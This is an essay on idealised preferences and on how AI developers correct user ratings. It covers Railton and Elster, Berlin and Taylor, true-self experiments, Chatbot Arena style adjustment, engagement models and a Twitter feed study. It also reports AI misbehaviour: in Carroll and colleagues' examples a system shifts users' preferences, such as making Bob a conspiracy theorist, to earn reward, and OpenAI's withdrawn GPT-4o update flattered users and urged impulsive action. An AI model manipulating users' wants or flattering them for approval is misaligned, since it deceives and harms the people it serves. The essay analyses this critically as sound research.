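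Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), separated the adviser from the person who needs advice. He imagines an actual person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because A+ has different needs.

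In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows that Lonnie is miserable partly because he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't detect in themselves. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make the dehydration worse, and that Lonnie won't much enjoy clear liquids. Weighing all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie.

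The view is appealing because it seems to correct Lonnie by his own standards. He wants to feel better, and milk won't help. Railton adds that the correction should matter to the person who receives it. If you doubt whether something you want is good for you, learning that a fully informed version of you would still want it should reduce the doubt, while learning that this version would want you not to want it should increase the doubt, even if the craving remains.

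But Lonnie's case is easy, like that of the electricity customer who misreads a tariff. Each has a clear goal but has picked a bad way to reach it. Idealisation is harder to apply when a person's goals compete, or when she is choosing what kind of life to lead.

### One adviser, many lives

Suppose a woman is choosing between life in a convent and life as a touring musician. Facts about each life would leave out what it is like to live it, so a better-informed version of her seems to need first-hand knowledge of both. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could have all the first-hand knowledge this requires, because some experiences depend on ignorance of others. His example is an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. Someone who remembers city life can't experience Amish life the way a person who has known nothing else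 does.

The adviser could try the lives in turn, but each would affect how he experienced the next. Sobel considered wiping the adviser's memory between lives and restoring all the memories at the end. The adviser would then have to compare dozens of incompatible lives at once, and it is hard to see why his reaction to that strange experience should decide which life is best for her.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that what people can appreciate also depends on their character. A solitary person at a party doesn't learn what the party is like for a gregarious one. To learn that, she would have to become gregarious, and might then lose her feel for the pleasures of solitude.

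Railton had partly anticipated the worry. We seem to know how one new fact would change a desire, as with Lonnie and the milk, so perhaps we can work out the effect of many facts by adding them one at a time. This works only if the order makes no difference, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". Sobel's argument suggests that the order often matters. Railton also points out that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so specifying all of A+'s beliefs might determine most of his desires too. But people who grow up together often share both, so the correlation could come from upbringing instead.

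A better reply is that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, not Lonnie-Plus, make clear liquids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where the objective probability of an event explains what a fully informed physicist would expect, rather than the other way round. If he is right, it hardly matters that nobody could be Lonnie-Plus, because an ordinary doctor can find the relevant facts.

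This works well for dehydration, but it is much less clear which facts would play the same role in the choice between the convent and the concert hall. An obvious candidate is how the woman would respond to each life, but then we have to decide whether to go by her response now, after a year in the convent, or after ten years on tour. Railton would accept that both lives might be equally good for her. In that case, her better-informed self wouldn't settle which one she really wants.

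### Setting the conditions

Defenders can also say that the woman needs only the relevant facts, presented fairly, rather than every fact about every life. But somebody then has to decide which facts are relevant and what counts as fair.

Joe, the customer who wavers between cake and fruit, could dwell on a diabetes ward or on his childhood birthdays. Both are part of what cake means in his life, and whichever he pictures more vividly will probably sway his choice. Brandt tried to keep values out of his procedure by banning persuasion, but the result still depends on when and how often Joe pictures each one. Harsanyi's "state of mind most conducive to rational choice" raises the same problem. It presumably excludes raw grief, although a mourner may understand what she has lost better than a calm person would.

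The procedure can also give repugnant answers. Harsanyi accepted that sadism, envy, resentment and malice might remain after it, and he excluded them from his measure of social welfare even when they were someone's true preferences. Railton leaves them in his account of what is good for a person. He thinks some people may be made in such a way that they need unappetising things to flourish, and he would rather call cruelty morally bad than insist that it could never benefit the cruel person. Harsanyi and Railton disagree about where to apply moral standards, but neither derives those standards from the better-informed self.

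Another objection is that A+ would be a stranger to A, so it isn't obvious why A should defer to him. Someone who knew everything might find A's pleasures dull and his worries childish. Sobel suggested that such an adviser might see A's life much as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and think A better off dead.

Railton's formula reduces this problem, since A+ has to imagine being in A's place. But Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside. He treats this as a measurement problem, pointing out that even asking people to reflect on their preferences can change those preferences, which doesn't prove that people have none. He suggests that we need a theory of how idealising disturbs what it measures. Physicists have such theories for thermometers because they can check one instrument against another, but no one has an independent measure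 of A's interests to check A+ against.

A person's idealised self has more authority when it is close to her actual self. Lonnie, for example, can read about dehydration, agree, and put down the milk. Small corrections like this rarely need philosophical defence, because the person can usually confirm them herself. As the idealised self becomes less like her, it can answer more questions, but we have less reason to call the answers hers.

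### Wants that shrink to fit

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's essay *Sour Grapes* (1982) asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, by his own preferences he loses nothing when somebody keeps them from him.

Better information would correct the fox in the French version of the fable, where he wrongly thinks the grapes are too green. But Elster reserves the term "adaptive preference" for cases in which the person sees the situation accurately and values it differently. Someone who fails to win a promotion may tell herself that her superiors fear her ability, which facts could refute. If she decides instead that the top job isn't worth having, she needn't be wrong about any fact.

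Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer prefers the countryside, moves to the city, and comes to prefer that. If he has learned something about city life, his new preference should generally survive a move back. If he has merely got used to the city, moving back will reverse it. In that case, his preference only reflects where he lives, so we can't use it to decide where he should live. Elster notes that the test is imperfect because addiction can also change preferences irreversibly. Raising everyone alternately in the city and the countryside would let them make an informed choice, but Elster suspects that they would end up with less character.

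Elster's practical test is whether the person could have done otherwise. If she wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, necessity can't have produced the want. Someone without that freedom may still have a want that is truly hers. If she also wants many things she can't have, that is some evidence that it is hers, because her wants don't generally shrink to fit her options. People can also train themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended, and Elster considers this compatible with freedom because it is deliberate.

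A person's contentment can mislead an observer about what she wants. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. One explanation is that good prospects raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests another, that soldiers with poor prospects had stopped wanting promotion.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and lacked reliable clean water. They hadn't thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme brought them information. Cases like this led Nussbaum to judge people's situations by a list of central capabilities, such as health, bodily integrity and education, whatever the people say they want. She asks governments to provide the opportunities and leave people free to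 decline them, so a person who chooses to fast can still do so.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warned against treating people in such situations as unable to choose for themselves. A woman who lets her husband eat first may want food as much as he does, but judge that deference protects her and her children. Her choice is reasonable given bad options, and overriding it without improving those options could leave her worse off. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, developed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She thinks outsiders should treat that judgment as a suspicion to discuss with the woman herself.

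Khader's expectation that a preference would change is still a claim about what a person would want in other circumstances. But people can test it, unlike a claim about A+, by improving her conditions and seeing whether she changes her mind.

### When the system changes what she wants

An AI system can also change what its users want, and may score better by doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, soothing her health worries may earn more reward than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

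To make the problem precise, Carroll and colleagues let the person's state of mind, θ, change over time. It includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can affect it. Over *H* steps, the system maximises

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores the system's action *a* at step *t*, and the change from situation *s<sub>t</sub>* to the next, as she would judge them in state θ. The formula is incomplete until someone decides which θ should do the judging.

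In one of their examples, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his original state of mind, Bob never wants to see them, and he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and each step is scored by the Bob of that moment, the total after *H* exposures is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

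so converting him pays from the third step onwards. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences avoids this, but it has its own problem if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives. The system would then keep him that way, and pull him back if he ever changed his mind.

In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A system that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step as a poet scores −10 by his new standards.

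Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

| Whose judgment counts | What this permits or rules out |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob, given three steps or more |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob even in a single step |
| The person at the start | Keeping a converted Bob converted, and making Derek miserable |
| The person as she would have developed without the system | Making Derek miserable; no aim of improving on her natural development |
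| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often little more than doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait that pleases her today and erodes her trust |
| One privileged state of mind | Whatever that state favours, even if it makes her lose that state |
| Every state of mind she could reach | Only what all of them rate at least as highly as inaction |

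Idealised preferences belong in the row with the privileged state of mind, as does coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to give an AI system the goals that humanity would have if it knew more. Carroll and colleagues don't object to a privileged standard that leads to good behaviour, but choosing one requires a value judgement. Even a well-chosen standard wouldn't prevent the system from changing the person. For example, if Derek's youthful ambition were the right standard, a system that served it would still turn him into someone who rejects it.

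The last row is their own proposal. A policy π passes if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score by the standards of θ, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any state of mind without making it worse for another. No version of the person loses out compared with inaction. But where her possible selves disagree sharply, as Bob's do, only inaction passes. A tutor or therapist who had to satisfy every self a client might become could rarely do much.

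Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't remove the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider people with two possible states of mind and no way back from the second. They prove that a system that scores each moment by the person's judgment at that moment will always move the person into the second state if it plans far enough ahead and can achieve a higher long-run average score there than the best it could achieve without the move. Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but adds others, because a system that can't foresee that clickbait will lose the person's trust will serve it.

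Carroll and colleagues place the RLHF training used for InstructGPT close to the row where the final judgment counts, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Training then favours whatever has won the raters over by the end, which may include flattery. The comparison is loose, and they also list the same training under the one-step row. Their deliberately simple examples prove only that each standard can fail. They don't show how often real systems change what people want.

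The value judgement is hard to avoid because the same numbers could apply to a welcome influence. If the system showed Bob difficult music instead of conspiracy theories, and he disliked it at first but later loved it, many people would approve of the system's persistence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even a designer who knows everything about how Bob's preferences change may sometimes be unable to identify the right standard from the formal structure.

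### Berlin's warning and Taylor's reply

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried about the political consequences of giving one version of a person authority over another. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, being one's own master. Self-mastery suggests a division between a "real" self that is rational and takes the long view and a lower self that follows impulse. Once people accept this division, someone else can claim to know what the real self wants and force the actual person to comply. Berlin thought that a state, a class or Rousseau's general will could also take the place of the real self.

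Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good can sometimes be justified. He objected to saying that their real selves agreed and so they haven't been coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone actually chooses with what he would choose if he were something he is not. A nurse who refuses to give Lonnie milk can honestly say that she is overruling him because milk would harm him. If she says instead that she is giving him what he really wants, she implies that he has nothing to complain about and that she doesn't have to justify overruling him.

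Railton's account concerns what is good for Lonnie, so it doesn't require the nurse to say this. Lonnie could have a right to drink the milk anyway. Berlin's argument therefore applies when someone uses a theory of idealised preference to claim a person's consent, but it doesn't refute the theory itself.

Charles Taylor replied in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979) that we can't do without some distinction between a person's deeper purposes and her passing desires. If freedom were measured only by how many actions other people prevent, communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights, might have counted as freer than Britain. We reject this conclusion because worship matters more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. But once we weigh obstacles by how much they matter, some turn out to be internal. An irrational fear of public speaking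 can keep someone from a career she would find fulfilling, and spite can wreck a relationship she values. Taylor thinks she would be freer without the fear or the spite, although nobody else is holding her back.

Taylor also argued that people can be wrong about which of their desires matter. A spiteful person may sincerely believe he is standing up for himself. He therefore can't be the final authority on whether he is free, and a friend may see this more clearly. But Taylor didn't think this gives officials the right to correct him, because people differ too much for any official doctrine or technique to identify their true purposes.

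Taylor is persuasive about fear and spite, partly because the people who have them often come to agree. Berlin's warning has more force when they never agree, or when the person correcting them stands to gain. A friend who says "you'll regret this" has to admit being wrong if the regret never comes, but someone who appeals to a "real self" whose wishes the person never expresses doesn't face that test.

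### Finding one's own values in other people

Berlin's warning would be weaker if people could reliably recognise someone else's true self. Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments on everyday judgments, raised doubts that they can, using the case of Mark Pierpont, a religious man who struggled with his attraction to men. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) reports Knobe's argument that people's views of who Pierpont really is depend on whether they think a gay life is worth living. The commentator Noah Millman replied that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the real Pierpont was probably the one in conflict.

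Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested the idea in experiments. In Study 1, 130 people read about someone who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a neutral way. They judged whether the change came from the person's true self, described as the deepest part of his being, or from a surface self learned from others. They were more likely to attribute good changes to the true self. The 201 people in Study 2 judged changes that liberals and conservatives would view differently, and their own values influenced which changes they attributed to the true self.

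*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Each participant judged four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as switching between cats and dogs. Half the participants read each moral story with the change in one direction, and half read it with the change reversed. On average, people attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. For example, 65% of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35% of those who read about someone sinking into it.

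This tendency has exceptions. More than half of the bad changes still counted as expressions of the true self. For a story about a boss, the effect was reversed, with 59% seeing the true self in the bad change and 44% in the good one.

The political study bears more directly on disputes about what people really want. The changes in a liberal direction included going from sexist to egalitarian and from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Those in a conservative direction included going from atheist to religious and from homosexuality to heterosexuality. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how far a true self that had always been there had emerged:

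| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each side saw more of the true self in changes that it approved of. The effect was much larger than in 2014, with a partial η² (a measure of the share of variation explained) of 0.35 instead of 0.04. Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let participants call themselves independents, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Conservatives still gave the "liberal" changes fairly high ratings, perhaps because some of those changes, such as going from greedy to generous, would also please most conservatives.

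In an exchange published as Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, the psychologist Nina Strohminger said that people show the same bias towards the good when they judge others, which suggests that they are not simply flattering themselves. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects beliefs about the true self to other judgments that vary with the observer's morals, including what a person values and whether she is happy. A designer who asks what raters value deep down is making a judgment of this kind.

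When participants in these experiments had little evidence about what was deepest in a person, they partly relied on their own view of what is good. Someone who imagines a rater's better-informed self has even less evidence. But participants had only a few sentences to go on, and nobody asked them what the person would want with full information. The experiments also don't rule out true selves or show that observers are always wrong about them.

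Observers consider what the person thinks, if they know it. In an experiment from *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019), participants read about Jim, who became a morally better or worse person, and rated how much his identity had changed. When Jim endorsed the change, participants' moral views made no detectable difference, and the average rating was about 76 whether he had become better or worse. When he didn't endorse it, participants thought his identity had changed much less if he had become good than if he had become bad. The overall effects were small, and a change of identity isn't quite the same as a departure from the true self.

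## Whose values enter when AI developers correct what users rate highly?

Companies that run AI products often decide that a user's rating is a poor guide to what the user wants, and they may discount it, adjust it, or replace it with another measure. Economists still disagree about when a choice counts as a mistake, but companies have to decide before they can release a product, and their decisions may affect hundreds of millions of people. Their substitute for users' true preferences varies from case to case, as do the reasons for trusting it over the ratings.

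### An update that test users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI also chooses how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

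Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI didn't report each change's effect separately, so we don't know how much the thumbs data contributed.

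A new signal can have this effect without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs data put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the thumbs data get 30% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 points. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by the same amount. The company chooses this weight, though the 1.5-point gap comes from the users who click the buttons.

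Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the measures in these A/B tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on them, so the A/B test was a weak check on the new thumbs-up signal.

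The only warning came from OpenAI's staff. Experienced model designers talk to each new model before launch, work the company describes as partly a matter of judgment and taste. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test at that stage measured. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' unease and its users' approval. It went with the users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

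OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It then monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model "wasn't meeting our expectations". So user feedback counted both for the update and against it. The company doesn't say how many people complained, or whether any of them had liked the model at first.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On this explanation, users' own judgments still set the standard, but their later ones count for more. The same account calls the model's answers "disingenuous", an objection about honesty that would apply even if users remained satisfied in the long term. The longer account adds concerns about people's welfare, citing mental health,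 emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

Long-term satisfaction, welfare and honesty support different corrections. Take a user who enjoys compliments, knows they are insincere and never regrets them. Her long-term satisfaction gives OpenAI no reason to stop flattering her, and her welfare may not either, but honesty still does. OpenAI had good grounds for withdrawing the update whether or not users secretly preferred the old version, and its accounts contain no evidence that most of them did.

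The company also promised that problems with a model's personality or honesty could block a release even when A/B results look good, and that staff would check for sycophancy before each release. It planned to let users choose between several default personalities and to look for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the default behaviour. The new launch rules shift authority from users' votes to employees' judgment, and the other two plans would return some of it to users.

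### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Public leaderboards correct ratings too, with a formula that anyone can inspect. On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and rank the AI models by their scores. (How such a ranking works as a voting rule is a separate matter.)

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, begins with a suspicion that the ranking was wrong. It asks why the small model GPT-4o mini did so well, and why Claude ranked so low when "anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with a lot of markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists. It therefore added these features to the formula:

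$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here β is a model's score, *z* measures how much the two answers differ in style, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, LMSYS divides the difference in the two answers' lengths by their combined length, then rescales the result to get *z*. Before rescaling, the result is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS fitted β and γ together, so ranking by β alone estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

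Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models have equal scores and one writes an answer that is longer by one unit of the rescaled measure, it should win about 56% of the votes. That is a modest advantage, but many models had similar scores, so it changed their ranks considerably:

| Model | Raw votes | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
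|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus could therefore be 8th, 10th, 14th or 16th on the same votes, depending on what the analyst chose to remove. The choice of features also affects how much each one seems to matter. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting, but 0.031 when it also adjusted for length, presumably because long answers tend to have more lists.

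LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison, is "to some extent up to our interpretation". It also points out that length and quality can have a common cause. Explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer longer and may make it better, so adjusting for length could take away credit the model deserves. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate length from quality.

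A trial could show that adding a numbered list to an otherwise identical answer wins votes, but not that those votes are mistaken. A list makes a recipe easier to follow, so someone who votes for it may have judged correctly what she needs, but most people would call the same formatting bad writing in a letter of condolence. LMSYS says the adjusted scores better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", which is reasonable to want to know. But they no longer measure what users prefer, and LMSYS itself says that how something is said also matters to human preference.

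Tone is even harder to separate from substance. In a later post on sentiment control, Arena, as the operator now calls itself, also adjusted for each answer's tone and number of emojis. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users write things like "Roast me" and want the model to do it properly.

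For those users, a harsh tone is the substance of the answer. Arena had another language model label the tone and told it to ignore the user's messages. An insult therefore gets the same label whether or not the user asked for it, and the formula treats it as style.

Some of Arena's other corrections are much easier to defend. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These voters favoured the answer on the left, so Arena added a term to correct for this. Few voters would object, since hardly anyone wants an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Arena also found that models did better when they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, and it removed that advantage too. That correction is more debatable, since a user might reasonably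 like an answer that continues in the same manner.

In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its leaderboard for models that search the web, and it returned to unadjusted scores there while it studied why. So what Arena treats as a distortion in one kind of conversation may count as a preference in another, at least for a time.

### What it takes to find the real influence

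*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out what it would take for better statistics to settle which influences on a vote are real. A reward model learns which features of an answer go together with winning votes, but a designer needs to know what would happen if she changed one feature and left the others alone. If accurate answers also tend to be long, a model may learn to reward length when raters cared only about accuracy, and it will then favour long answers that are wrong.

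Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list assumptions that would be enough for the recorded votes to reveal these causes. Some of the examples in the last column are theirs:

| Assumption | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded vote is the rater's actual preference for that pair | She clicks the wrong button |
| No hidden confounders | Nothing about the rater affects both the answers she sees and how she votes | Doctors ask specialist questions and like technical answers |
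| Sufficient features | The chosen features capture everything in the text that affects the vote | Nobody thought to include flattery |
| Overlap | Every combination of features can occur in the data | Complete answers are rarely short |

The problem with the doctors arises because users write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and approve of them. A reward model trained without information about who voted may learn to score medical answers higher for using jargon, even when the reader is a patient. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the link between raters' expertise and the prompts they rate, but developers often collect votes from people who are asking their own questions.

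Poor overlap made reward models less accurate in an experiment where the researchers set the true preferences themselves. They took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated votes from a reward that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on data in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. With no correlation, a model correctly predicted 69.3% of new votes on data like its training data, and 64.5% on data where truthful answers tended to follow instructions badly. With a correlation of 0.9, it still got 67.6% on the first kind of data but only 57.8% on the second, so a developer who tested only on the first kind would hardly notice the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem could plausibly arise in practice.

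Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also studied raters with different aims. In a well-known dataset, some comparisons record which answer is more helpful and others which is more harmless, and the two sets contain different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels so that every comparison had a verdict for each aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore train models on data in which the raters' aims matched their prompts to varying degrees, then test them on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness verdict on a prompt designed to provoke harm.

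When the rater's aim always matched the prompt in training, every model scored below 55% on cases where the two didn't match, not much better than guessing. More varied data helped all of them. A model that formed one description of the answer and then scored it separately for each aim did better than one that mixed the aim in from the start. It improved further when training penalised it for producing descriptions from which a second network could predict the rater's aim. But these methods require knowing each rater's aim, which developers usually don't. The researchers suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their aims from other information.

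Even a fully successful causal analysis would not settle the argument about corrections, because it only identifies what causes people to vote as they do. If praise makes people click thumbs-up, then praise is a real cause of approval, and a flawless causal reward model will reward it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give length and formatting as examples of "spurious features", but their framework also allows length to affect what raters want, and in one of their examples the ideal length depends on the task. Whether length is spurious is therefore partly an empirical question, but once we know that flattery wins approval, whether it should count is not an empirical question.

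### Engagement and the bowl of chips

Social media companies have faced the same problem for longer, with a weaker signal. Their ranking systems mostly predict what a user will click, share or linger over, and treat this engagement as evidence that she wants to see it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills the bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them, though she may have been hoping he would take the bowl away.

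To keep greed out of the explanation, they assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy but can't observe their happiness. The user has two decision-makers inside her. "System 1" is impulsive and moves to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. "System 2" looks ahead, decides whether to open the app at all, and decides when to leave if system 1 isn't interested. Let *v* be the average value of a post to system 2 and *W* the value of the time it takes. After each post, system 2 remains interested with probability *q*, and system 1 wants another with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. The average length of a session, *T*, and the average benefit to system 2, *S*, are then

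$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each covers the posts she wants to read, and the second covers the posts she goes on reading after she has had enough. If *S* would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. With *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.6, for example:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
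| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

In the last two rows, the user reads eight posts per session, but in one she gains nothing over spending her time elsewhere and in the other she gains a good deal. The platform can't tell which case it is in from session lengths alone. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero benefit. Past that setting she quits altogether, which looks to the platform like a loyal customer leaving without warning.

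Impulsive appeal isn't necessarily bad. Posts that leave people wanting more may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. A platform can reasonably keep offering content that is good for its users.

The model depends on whose benefit *S* measures. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones and the impulsive ones as an obstacle. The equations don't require this, and Joe, the cafeteria customer who values small pleasures, could object that his impulsive preferences are also his own.

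### What Twitter users said they wanted

Asking people is one way to check whether engagement misrepresents what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

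The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the latest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary:

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of her political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
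| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, what held users' attention differed from what they said they wanted. But across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The study therefore supports correcting engagement for political tweets, but gives little support to the idea that engagement is a poor measure of what people want in general.

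Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person said she most wanted, out of the roughly 20 she had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, and with them much of the hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When people said what they wanted, they were partly asking to hear less from those they disagreed with.

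Earlier research on Facebook had found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be a considered preference rather than a reflex. If so, prioritising reflective answers over impulsive ones gives developers no grounds for removing that preference.

The researchers tested a revised feed that, when a user had rated several tweets equally, gave priority to those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The change may well be an improvement, but its justification is that less hostility is good for society, since users had expressed no preference among the equally rated tweets.

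The stated-preference feeds were exploratory and drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more often Democrats, and the study covered only one point in time. These limits make it hard to predict what a real feed built on stated preferences would look like. They matter less for the gap between engagement and stated value for political tweets, because that gap was measured by comparing what the same people saw in two existing feeds.

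### Waiting for the consequences

Milli's participants judged each tweet just after reading it, and ChatGPT users can rate an answer as soon as it appears, before they know how things will turn out. Someone who hears that her business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up today and feel differently after losing her savings. Hindsight feedback means asking her then. She is still the judge, so the designer doesn't have to decide what is good for her, and she now knows how the plan turned out.

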